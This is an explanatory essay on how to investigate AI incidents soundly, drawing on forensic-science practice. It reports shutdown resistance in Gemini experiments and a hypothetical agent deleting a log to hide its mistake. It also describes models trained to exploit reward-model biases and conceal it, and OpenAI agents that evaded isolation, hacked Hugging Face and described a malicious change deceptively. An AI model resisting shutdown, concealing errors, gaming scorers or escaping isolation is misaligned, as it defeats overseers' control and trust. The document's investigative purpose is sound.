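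That increase alone would not rule out a drive for self-preservation, so they made two further changes. First, they kept the clear instructions but told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made it resist, but it complied every time. Second, they restored the original instructions and moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. A model with survival as a goal in itself should still have resisted, while a model with only the goal of finishing its task would have had no reason to. The model again complied every time.

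The researchers had adjusted the instructions while watching Gemini, so they might have found wording that suited only that model. To check, they gave the same wording to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which also complied in every one of 500 runs. However, besides settling priorities, the clearer wording told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, believing this was how to accept a shutdown.

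Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions did not eliminate all resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their setup and confirmed that it was less effective than their own. This makes the "ambiguity" explanation hard to test, because investigators may be tempted to call instructions clear only if they work. A fairer test would be to have people who hadn't seen the results rate the clarity of each version, then check whether their ratings predicted compliance.

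Gemini may instead have thought the shutdown was part of a puzzle. Its reasoning raised this possibility in 33% of non-compliant runs with the original instructions and in 89% of non-compliant runs with a warning. Gemini would also have learned from clear priorities that there was no puzzle to solve, so compliance could have risen to 100% because it was no longer confused about priorities or because it no longer suspected a puzzle.

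The main objection in the online discussion was that an explicit order may have overridden the model's motive to avoid shutdown. In the commenter's view, the model had identified that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but gave priority to following instructions. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from seeking to survive across all tasks. The experiment gave evidence of the narrower behaviour, which was enough to explain everything the researchers had observed.

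The commenter did not think this distinction made the behaviour less worrying, because a model that works out the value of survival afresh in each task would still resist shutdown in most tasks. The researcher thought the distinction mattered a great deal, because developers could control a goal that comes from the instructions by writing better instructions. They disagreed more about future risk than about what had happened in the test, so further edits to the maths problems would not settle the disagreement. In the study, Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and concludes only that this test is too sensitive to its instructions to measure one.

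### Writing down the rivals first

Investigators of the deleted log could use the same approach before looking at any features. They would write down each explanation they take seriously, then look for edits that should change the deletion rate under one explanation but not another. The table gives predictions for the three explanations already suggested.

| Edit to the transcript | Hiding its mistake | Habit of clearing old logs | Taking "free some disk space" too literally |
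|---|---|---|---|
| The database change succeeds | Fewer deletions | No change | No change |
| The engineer already knows about the mistake | Fewer deletions | No change | No change |
| The log takes up almost no space | No change | No change | Fewer deletions |
| The log dates from that morning | No change | Fewer deletions | No change |

The investigators should also include a neutral edit of similar length, because Anthropic's neutral words changed behaviour by themselves. They should decide in advance how large a difference would count. If none of the four edits changes the deletion rate, they should consider that the real cause may be missing from the table.

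Suppose the agent deletes the log in 60 of 100 unedited runs and in 57 of 100 runs edited so that the database change succeeds. The deletion rate falls by three percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 11. Hiding the mistake therefore can't account for most of the deletions, but it could account for about a quarter of them. The investigators would need roughly 380 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of ten points.

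Resampling shows what the model tends to do from a given point, which is slightly different from why it acted as it did in the incident. Suppose a larger experiment finds that the deletion rate falls from 60% to 45% when there is no mistake to hide. It would be reasonable to say that the mistake raised the risk of deletion by 15 percentage points, but nobody can tell whether the original deletion would have happened without it.

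### What a successful intervention leaves open

Investigators can edit a transcript to test whether events, such as the mistake or the engineer's request, influenced the model's behavior. To test a claim about a feature, they have to change the model's internal activity. If suppressing the "concealment" feature cuts the deletion rate from 60% to 20%, the feature can influence the deletion, but "concealment" could still be the wrong name for it.

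The feature's direction might overlap with another that matters more. Suppose d is the "concealment" direction and e is a direction for deleting files, both of length 1. Moving the activations a distance α along d also moves them α × (d · e) along e. If α = 10 and d · e = 0.3, they move 3 along e. If activity along e normally varies by about 1, the investigators have made a large change to file deletion when they meant to change only concealment.

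In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu describe an example from work by Makelov and colleagues. Replacing activity along the seemingly correct direction for a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it within the same small group of directions. The successful intervention therefore could not show that the model had been using the feature.

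An intervention may also activate a pathway that was inactive during the incident, or damage something the model needs to act sensibly at all. Investigators can check for damage by suppressing random directions of the same size and by testing whether the altered model still does ordinary clean-ups properly. They should also keep the change within the range of activity seen in real transcripts. Making a feature ten times as active as it was in the incident may show effects it could have, but gives little evidence of its role in the incident.

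To test the name "concealment", investigators need situations where it and its rivals predict different behaviour. They could increase the feature's activation while the model writes a progress report after making an error, with no files involved. If the feature represents concealment, the model should leave out the error more often. If it represents private files, the report should stay much the same, but the model might become more careful about who can open a document.

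Researchers rarely explain why their interventions support the mechanism they name. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random, and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two people then coded another 30 papers from their titles and abstracts and found no such section, though an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has one. Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, state how the evidence supports it and on what assumptions, test at least one of those assumptions, and explain what would change if that assumption failed.

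For the log case, such a statement might read: "We claim that this direction contributed to the deletion. We assume that suppressing it does not impair file deletion in general. In 100 harmless clean-ups, suppressing it reduced deletions by two percentage points. If the assumption is wrong, our result may reflect damage to the agent's ability to delete files. We have not established that the direction represents concealment."

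## Blind verification and tests with known answers

After testing an explanation against its rivals, the analyst may still conclude that the agent deleted the log to hide its mistake. If the company then asks a colleague to check the work, the colleague can read the finished report and find faulty arithmetic, missing controls and claims that go further than the evidence. But every feature in the report already has a label, and someone who first sees a feature labelled "concealment" will have trouble noticing that "discretion" would have fitted just as well. In blind verification, the colleague instead examines the evidence without knowing what the first analyst concluded. The company can do both checks, but the blind one has to come first, because reading the report reveals the analyst's conclusions.

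A blind verifier should not see the first analyst's report or know which features the analyst selected, what the analyst called them, how confident the analyst was, or who the analyst was. A request for verification can also reveal the first analyst's conclusion if only some conclusions are checked. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) report in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that fingerprint laboratories routinely verify identifications but differ on whether they verify other conclusions. In a laboratory that verifies only identifications, the second examiner knows that a colleague has found a match before looking at either print. A company that sent only its findings of misconduct for verification would give the same hint, so it should also send cases in which the first analyst found none.

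### How often blind examiners disagree

Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72.4% of respondents said that the colleague verifying their work "rarely" disagreed with their conclusions, and 22.4% said "never". Either the examiners are nearly always right, or verifiers who know the first answer tend to accept it.

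Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (2020), using real cases. A summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services gives the main figures. Second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions about the strength of the evidence when they were blind, and with 12.5% when they were not. The odds of disagreement were therefore 0.423 ÷ 0.577 ≈ 0.73 and 0.125 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.14, a ratio of about five. (Disagreement itself was only 3.4 times as common, so "five times the odds" should not be read as "five times as often".)

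Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. They take this as clear evidence of bias, and deference is the obvious explanation. But nobody knew which guns had fired the bullets, so the study can't show that the blind examiners were more accurate. A second examiner who knows the first conclusion may sometimes agree because it helps them notice a real similarity they would otherwise have missed.

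Ulery and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew which fingerprints matched. They retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints that each had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. In the first test, these examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs, an error called a false negative. The second test covered 226 of those errors, and the examiners repeated 68 of them, so a fresh look by the same person caught about 70%.

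The researchers estimated how many errors a different examiner would have caught by using the answers other examiners had given to the same pairs in the first test. They calculated that an independent examiner would have contradicted 81% of the false exclusions and confirmed the other 19%. If a second examiner verified every exclusion blind, the rate of false exclusions would fall from 8.8% to about 1.7%, compared with 2.7% if examiners rechecked their own.

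Much of the advantage of having a different examiner verify a result came from differences in skill. Examiners with high error rates made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen verifier was likely to be better than the examiner who had made the error. A company with only two people who can interpret model internals may not get this benefit.

Contradicting an error is also easier than correcting it. When the examiners changed their minds about the 226 false negatives, they made a correct identification in only 47 cases. They called the comparison inconclusive in 97 and decided the print was unusable in 14. Blind verifiers also contradict correct answers. When the first examiner made an identification but rated the comparison difficult, a second examiner reached the same decision only 55% of the time. A disagreement over a hard case is a reason to look again, but it doesn't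 show which examiner was wrong.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

In 2023 the company Collaborative Testing Services sent firearms examiners several bullets from a known gun and asked whether four others had come from it. None had. Scurich and Albright set aside one of the four that was easy to exclude because a completely different type of gun had fired it. On the other three, examiners reported a false match in 19.2% of their answers. One examiner who did so had asked a colleague to verify the conclusion, and the colleague, who knew what the conclusion was, agreed.

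In a 2024 Rhode Island case, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American says they focused on a few markings that lined up and overlooked a difference between rounded and square corners. Non-blind verification then compounded the mistake, and three signatures on a report can make a conclusion look much better supported than it is.

Blind verification would have helped in both cases, but it can't prevent two people from making the same mistake independently. On one of the hard bullets in the 2023 test, 57 of 280 examiners wrongly reported a match. If one of them had asked a randomly chosen colleague to examine the same bullet without knowing the first result, the colleague would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of making the same error. The chance could have been higher, because the bullets varied between test kits and some kits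 were probably more misleading than others.

In the log case, two blind analysts might read the passages that most strongly activate a feature and both label it "concealment". If the feature was responding to the words "audit log" during the incident, both would be wrong even though they agreed.

### Placing the incident in a line-up

Examiners usually compare crime scene evidence with a sample from one suspect. In an evidence line-up, they receive the suspect's sample among several others, called foils, that the laboratory knows don't match. An examiner who expects a match then doesn't know which sample is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a foil, the laboratory knows it is an error, whereas it can't tell a false match from a true one when the suspect's sample is the only one provided.

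The foils also help estimate how often examiners would wrongly pick an innocent suspect's sample. Suppose examiners pick a foil in 10% of line-ups that contain five foils and an innocent suspect's sample. Each foil is then picked about 2% of the time, and the suspect's sample should be too, if it resembles the evidence no more closely than the foils do. That condition fails when the suspect was found through a database search, because the search selects for resemblance. If the FBI had compared the Madrid print with Mayfield's and five prints chosen at random, Mayfield's would still have stood out. The other 19 candidates that the computer returned would have been better foils.

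The evidence on line-ups is suggestive but indirect. In the handwriting experiment that Krane and colleagues defended, the group with three suspects to choose from made no false identifications, but it also received no biasing information. The 2023 bullet test shows that the choice of foils matters, because a line-up of easy ones would suggest that examiners almost never err. Only one examiner in 279 reported a match with the easy bullet, compared with 18% to 20% for each of the hard ones.

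Some participants in that test assumed that there must be a match. Examiners who use line-ups therefore need to know that the right answer may be "none of them", and some line-ups should contain no match.

A line-up with several foils could add a day's work, since the firearms examiners in the survey most often reported spending two to four hours on a typical case with bullets. Someone also has to find or make the foils. Foils that are too different from the evidence offer no protection, while very similar ones may lead examiners to call a true match inconclusive.

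A verifier of model internals could receive the incident in a similar line-up. The following procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested.

1. Before the verifier starts, the case manager writes down what will count as agreement with the first analyst.
2. The manager hides the incident among nine harmless transcripts that the first analyst has not used, and gives all ten new codes. In some practice sets, all ten are harmless.
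3. The verifier receives the saved model, the transcripts up to each delete command, and the question "what contributed to this command?" The first analyst's features, labels and graphs stay hidden.
4. The verifier chooses a method of ranking features, writes it down, and applies it to all ten transcripts. The verifier then labels the highest-ranked features from passages of unrelated text.
5. For each transcript, the verifier records the best explanation, the main alternative and a level of confidence, and names any transcript that looks like concealment. "Can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
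6. The manager stores a dated copy and only then compares it with the first analyst's record. If the two disagree, a third analyst who knows neither conclusion examines the disputed point.

The staged release of information described earlier helps protect the first analyst's reading from contextual bias. This procedure tests whether someone else reaches the same reading. Step 2 uses new harmless transcripts because the original nine may have made the incident look unusual by chance.

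Some agreement will occur by chance. A verifier who guesses will pick the incident out of ten transcripts one time in ten. If 200 features are active at the delete command and two analysts each pick 20 at random, they will share two on average, so an overlap of two or three is uninformative. An overlap of all 20 may be just as uninformative if both analysts applied the same formula to the same activations.

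### Repeating the analysis, changing the analyst, changing the method

Investigators can check a finding in three ways, and each leaves some errors undetected.

| Check | Example from the log case | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same analysis | Train the feature dictionary again from a different random start | A method that is consistently wrong |
| Give the same data to another analyst | A blind verifier labels the features again | A misleading dictionary that both analysts use |
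| Use another method | Edit the transcript so that there is no mistake to hide, and rerun the agent | An assumption that both methods share |

Repeatability is how consistently people agree with their own earlier answers, and reproducibility is how consistently different people agree. Measuring repeatability helps to interpret reproducibility. Ulery and colleagues found that, for pairs of fingerprints that did not match, examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Most examiners who changed their answers moved between a definite answer and an inconclusive one, which suggests that the cases were borderline. If two analysts disagree about "concealment", the company should first check whether each would give the same answer twice.

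Software can give inconsistent results too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), researchers searched for circuits in three small language models performing simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agreed with its subject. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, so some examples were repeated and others left out, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

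The average across all models and tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections with that score would share about 14. On average, the circuits also gave different answers from the full model on 44% of inputs. They were therefore poor explanations, and better ones might be more stable.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. For one model and task, changing two settings replaced a circuit of 28 connections with one of ten, and the two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the small circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs and the large one on 19%. An investigator could have published either as the mechanism, and readers would have had no reason to suspect from its accuracy that the other existed.

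Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. An incident produces only one transcript, so investigators would have to resample from a set of similar ones, which shows whether the circuit is typical of such cases. For a single transcript and comparison, they can calculate a component's effect exactly, but the result depends on the comparison they choose. The study covered one family of search methods and did not test attribution graphs. It also counted every connection equally, so the circuits may have had a stable core that the index did not reflect.

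Feature dictionaries vary as well. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of the model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were common to different seeds. If the "concealment" feature belonged to the other 70%, a verifier with a newly trained dictionary might find no matching feature.

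A missing feature doesn't necessarily mean the first analyst was wrong. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on the small model GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, but most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none.

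The features that almost never reappeared tended to matter less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Their automatically generated labels more often described fragments of words, and GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its label alone.

Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every dictionary. Each dictionary divided that region differently. For example, one might have a single feature for "concealment" where another has separate features for "leaving things out" and "removing traces". A verifier who can't find the original feature should therefore test whether a combination of several others reproduces its direction.

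For an important finding, the company could train, say, 20 dictionaries and report how many contain the feature. This would be expensive, and finding the feature in all 20 would show only that the method produces it consistently, since every dictionary would have learned from the same text. It would not show whether "concealment" is the right name for the feature.

### Errors that come with the tools

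Two analysts who have never spoken to each other can still produce reports that look independent but contain the same error, if they use the same dictionary, automatic labels and AI assistant. If the assistant has labelled a feature "concealment", both analysts will start from that word. If its summary of the transcript omits the engineer's standing instruction to clear old logs, neither analyst will know about the instruction.

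A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens agreement. Suppose an analyst reports concealment in 80% of cases where it was the cause and 20% of cases where it was not. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose half of the false reports come from a bad label in a dictionary that both analysts use. The label misleads both of them in 10% of innocent cases, and in the other 90% each makes an independent error one time in nine. Both then report concealment in 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11% of innocent cases, instead of 4%. If their correct reports are still independent, the ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.11, or a little under 6. The second analyst's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Adding more analysts who use the same dictionary would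 not fix this, because the label would still mislead all of them in 10% of innocent cases.

The verifier should use a different feature dictionary where possible, write labels before seeing the automatic ones, and avoid the first analyst's AI assistant. An assistant from another developer is better than a second copy of the same one, although models trained on similar text may share some tendencies. Resampling is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on feature labels. The company can also test how often analysts accept a wrong label by putting a false one into a practice case and counting how many notice.

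### Auditing games

A practice case is most useful when somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model and not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams did not know the objective, but they could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

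Several teams found the objective and the specific biases, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed. An outside analyst who receives only the model after an incident may fail for the same reason.

One model is too few to compare tools reliably. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways: training on conversations that displayed it, and training on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

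The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
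| Chat, plus varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model helped by writing many different prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. They helped somewhat with models trained on invented documents, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, and sometimes it saw the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis.

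The poor result for autoencoders may not apply to incident investigations. The agent received features from 50 general-purpose prompts, many of which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour. An incident investigator has the transcript in which the behaviour occurred and can examine the features active in it.

Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A company can't take 35.5% or 58% as its own investigation's chance of success, because these rates depend on which flaws the researchers chose and how they implanted them. For models trained on invented documents, for example, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs.

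Planted flaws differ from real incidents in more basic ways. All 56 models had a flaw, and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none. Listing ten guesses is also much easier than giving a company one explanation. And the auditor in the benchmark has to find out what the model does, while the researchers already know why it does it, whereas after an incident everybody knows what the model did and the dispute is about why.

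A game for incident investigators could present the same harmful action with different known causes. Researchers might train one agent to hide its mistakes and another to clear old logs, and give a third ambiguous instructions. They would collect a transcript from each in which the agent deletes a log after a botched database change, then ask blind analysts to explain the deletion. The analysts should also receive transcripts from an ordinary agent following a clear request. The most useful result would be how often the analysts mistook one cause for another, especially how often they reported concealment when there was none.

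Even then, the researchers would know what they had trained the agent to do, but not necessarily why it acted in a particular run. An agent trained to hide mistakes might still delete a log because the disk was full. Resampling the transcripts with and without the mistake would help them discard cases in which the planted cause made no difference.

### What a fair test needs

A proficiency test measures how well individual examiners do their job. Scurich and Albright say a good one should include hard questions as well as easy ones, so that it can distinguish the best examiners from the worst. Commercial firearms tests usually produce error rates of 1% or less, and the president of Collaborative Testing Services has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. A test of model analysts would also be too easy if the guilty agent always wrote "I must hide this" just before deleting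 the log.

The organisers also have to decide in advance how to score every answer, including "inconclusive". In the 2023 test, examiners gave 840 answers about the three hard bullets: 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 inconclusive results. The error rate is 19% if inconclusive answers count as acceptable, 37% if the scorer leaves them out, and 68% if they count as wrong. None of these rules is right for every purpose. An inconclusive answer is sensible if the marks are too poor to support anything else, but an examiner could also avoid all errors by never reaching a conclusion. Scurich and Albright suggest asking for a confidence rating with every judgement instead, which shows how well examiners can tell matches from non-matches without grouping all their uncertain answers together.

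Scorers also need to know the correct answers. Collaborative Testing Services accepted "inconclusive" as a correct answer partly because it was the most common response. Consensus can be a reasonable standard when nobody knows the answer, but it can't reveal an error that most examiners make. In a test of model analysts, scoring by consensus would mark a wrong answer as correct if most analysts had relied on the same misleading label.

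Everyone should also face questions of the same difficulty. One member of the committee that reviewed the 2023 test bought two kits and found clear marks on the bullets in one but not in the other. Interpretability has an advantage over firearms examination here because organisers can give every analyst an identical copy of the model and transcript.

The remaining requirements are to exclude irrelevant information and to forbid non-blind verification. Telling participants that they are taking a test may itself bias them. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work since 2015. One examiner recognised a mock case because the gun smelled too old. Examiners who spotted a test won a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test owed the laboratory's director a dollar.

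A 2025 analysis led by Scurich found that Houston's examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test. If that is right, tests that examiners know about may underestimate errors in ordinary work, where examiners give definite answers more often. The evidence is limited because only three of the 11 examiners spotted the tests. Undark reports that other researchers dispute the analysis and that the journal has begun investigating concerns about it.

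Hidden tests can also produce reassuring results. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018), examiners working under casework conditions reached 53 conclusions about cartridge cases whose origin the organisers knew, and none was misleading. But only 22 of the conclusions were about cartridge cases from different guns, so the true rate of false matches could have been as high as about 13%.

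A company could hide practice incidents among its analysts' real ones, but few companies have enough real incidents for the practice ones to go unnoticed. Even if the analysts made no errors on twelve hidden tests in a year, their true error rate could still be 22%. Companies would learn more by pooling their tests. AI analysts could take thousands of tests, enough to measure even small error rates, as long as they did not recognise the tests and behave differently.

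## Who investigates, what is published and how certainty is worded

After a real incident, the analyst usually works for somebody who could lose money or reputation over it, a risk nobody faces in a practice incident. Adversarial allegiance is experts' tendency to reach conclusions that support the side that hired them. Dror lists it among the organisational sources of bias, and says experts can reach different conclusions about identical evidence depending on who hired them.

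Lawyers can also pick experts who already lean their way, so a disagreement between the two sides' experts doesn't prove that being hired changed anyone's mind. To address this, Murrie and colleagues ran a 2013 experiment with forensic experts who believed one side had hired them, and still found an allegiance effect. Extending this finding to analysts of model internals is an inference.

Experts can feel this kind of pressure even when there is no trial. Dror suggests that pathologists may avoid calling a death in police custody a homicide, because a ruling of "natural" or "undetermined" often spares everyone a full investigation. Similarly, a developer's analyst might find it easier to conclude "operational failure" than "misaligned model".

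In the log case, suppose the botched database change destroyed a customer's orders, and the customer sues. The developer's analyst has read many transcripts in which users gave vague instructions, so readily believes that the agent took "free some disk space" too literally. The customer's lawyer asks an expert whether the agent hid its mistake, so the expert starts with features related to secrecy. An outside evaluator has no stake in the lawsuit, but may have spent years studying deceptive models, which favours a finding of "concealment". The evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation to investigate the next incident, which favours a milder finding.

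All three could be honest and competent, yet each could rank the features by a defensible rule that puts a different explanation at the top. An auditor would have trouble detecting this afterwards.

The wording of the question can also favour one account. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate their most serious incidents in depth, ideally with independent researchers, and to ask what underlying "motives" drove the misbehaviour. Asking this assumes there was a motive. Asking "What contributed to this command?" leaves more room for other explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction.

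### METR's access to Anthropic

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July 2026, it was discussing a review in which METR would see transcripts and be able to run the models, according to SecurityBrief. The agreement Anthropic announced in September was broader, letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic's summary of the terms doesn't mention access to the models' internal activity.

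The arrangement with METR was useful before METR reported anything, because preparing evidence for an outsider exposed a gap in Anthropic's own selection of transcripts. Anthropic had first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

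Searches in November 2026 found no METR report on these incidents. METR published a report on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the incident investigation.

It is also unclear how much METR will be free to publish. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR can publish assessments of risks and incidents without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says METR may also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether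 it agrees.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had much less generous terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment took 11 weeks, so it must have begun before the October announcement. That may explain the difference, but METR had also agreed to investigate the incidents before the announcement.

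### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate for METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

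The investigators' main evidence was those messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Neither measures internal activity. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model that drove most of the incident or resample its decisions, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. Their conclusions about why the agents acted therefore rest on what the agents wrote and did.

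OpenAI chose the dates to be covered and the seven questions for the investigators to answer, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI also supplied the data. The investigators had planned to spend two days at its offices, but their drafts led to questions about how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. Their analysis still covers only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so it can't show how those agents differed from the rest.

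Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so AI analysts did much of the reading, which caused problems. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository and had given it an innocuous description. The AI analyst that summarised this didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the same behaviour and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change.

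For at least one claim, the investigators drew 30 agents' transcripts at random instead of choosing examples by hand. Nine of those agents had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but readers know that the investigators didn't pick the nine because they made a compelling story.

Outside investigators can also reach a different conclusion about motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal benchmark solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their argument is persuasive because it doesn't rely only on the agents' explanations. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text for any of their tasks, so they had little need to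 steal answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text.

The investigators disclose more about the pressures on them than most forensic experts do. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can take this pressure into account, but they can't tell which sentences it changed.

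OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report states that the outside assessment informed its analysis, while the outside investigators had relied on OpenAI for their data and an explanation of those data. Where the two accounts agree, they are therefore not two independent findings.

### What readers need in order to judge the selection

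If the company in the log case publishes its report, readers need the following disclosures to judge whether the analysts chose their evidence fairly. The example entries are invented.

| Disclosure | Example entry | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| When each analyst learned what | "Analyst A labelled the feature on 3 May and learned about the botched change on 5 May." | Whether the story could have influenced the label |
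| Every analysis anyone ran | "We examined six tokens and drew eight attribution graphs. We show one." | How many chances there were to find something striking |
| The selection rule | "On 1 May we decided to report the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on the command." | Whether the analysts chose features for their labels |
| Comparison rates | "The feature was active in 24 of 40 harmless deletions." | How unusual the finding is |
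| Failed tests | "The agent deleted the log in 60 of 100 unedited runs, and in 57 of 100 with no mistake to hide." | Which predictions the explanation got wrong |
| Disagreements | "The blind verifier labelled the feature 'private files'." | How much depends on one person's reading |
| Changes of conclusion | "Analyst A changed 'keeping something private' to 'concealment' on 5 May." | What prompted the final wording |

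METR's work includes good examples of what to publish and how to word certainty. After Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

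Wijk and colleagues disclosed a mistake that is especially relevant to labelling. They first took "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, to mean a phase of a collective project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Anyone reading the messages with the first interpretation would have mistaken a conversation about another agent for a plan with stages. If they had corrected this without disclosing it, readers would have had less reason to question their interpretation of other terms.

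### Secrets, and what a reviewer can check without them

Developers have real reasons to withhold evidence. The log transcript might contain customers' data or passwords, and a transcript of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's November report make the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

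Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Auditors of company accounts can work in private because they apply established rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. They have no settled methods for naming features either. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see the alternative interpretations when evidence is ambiguous in this way.

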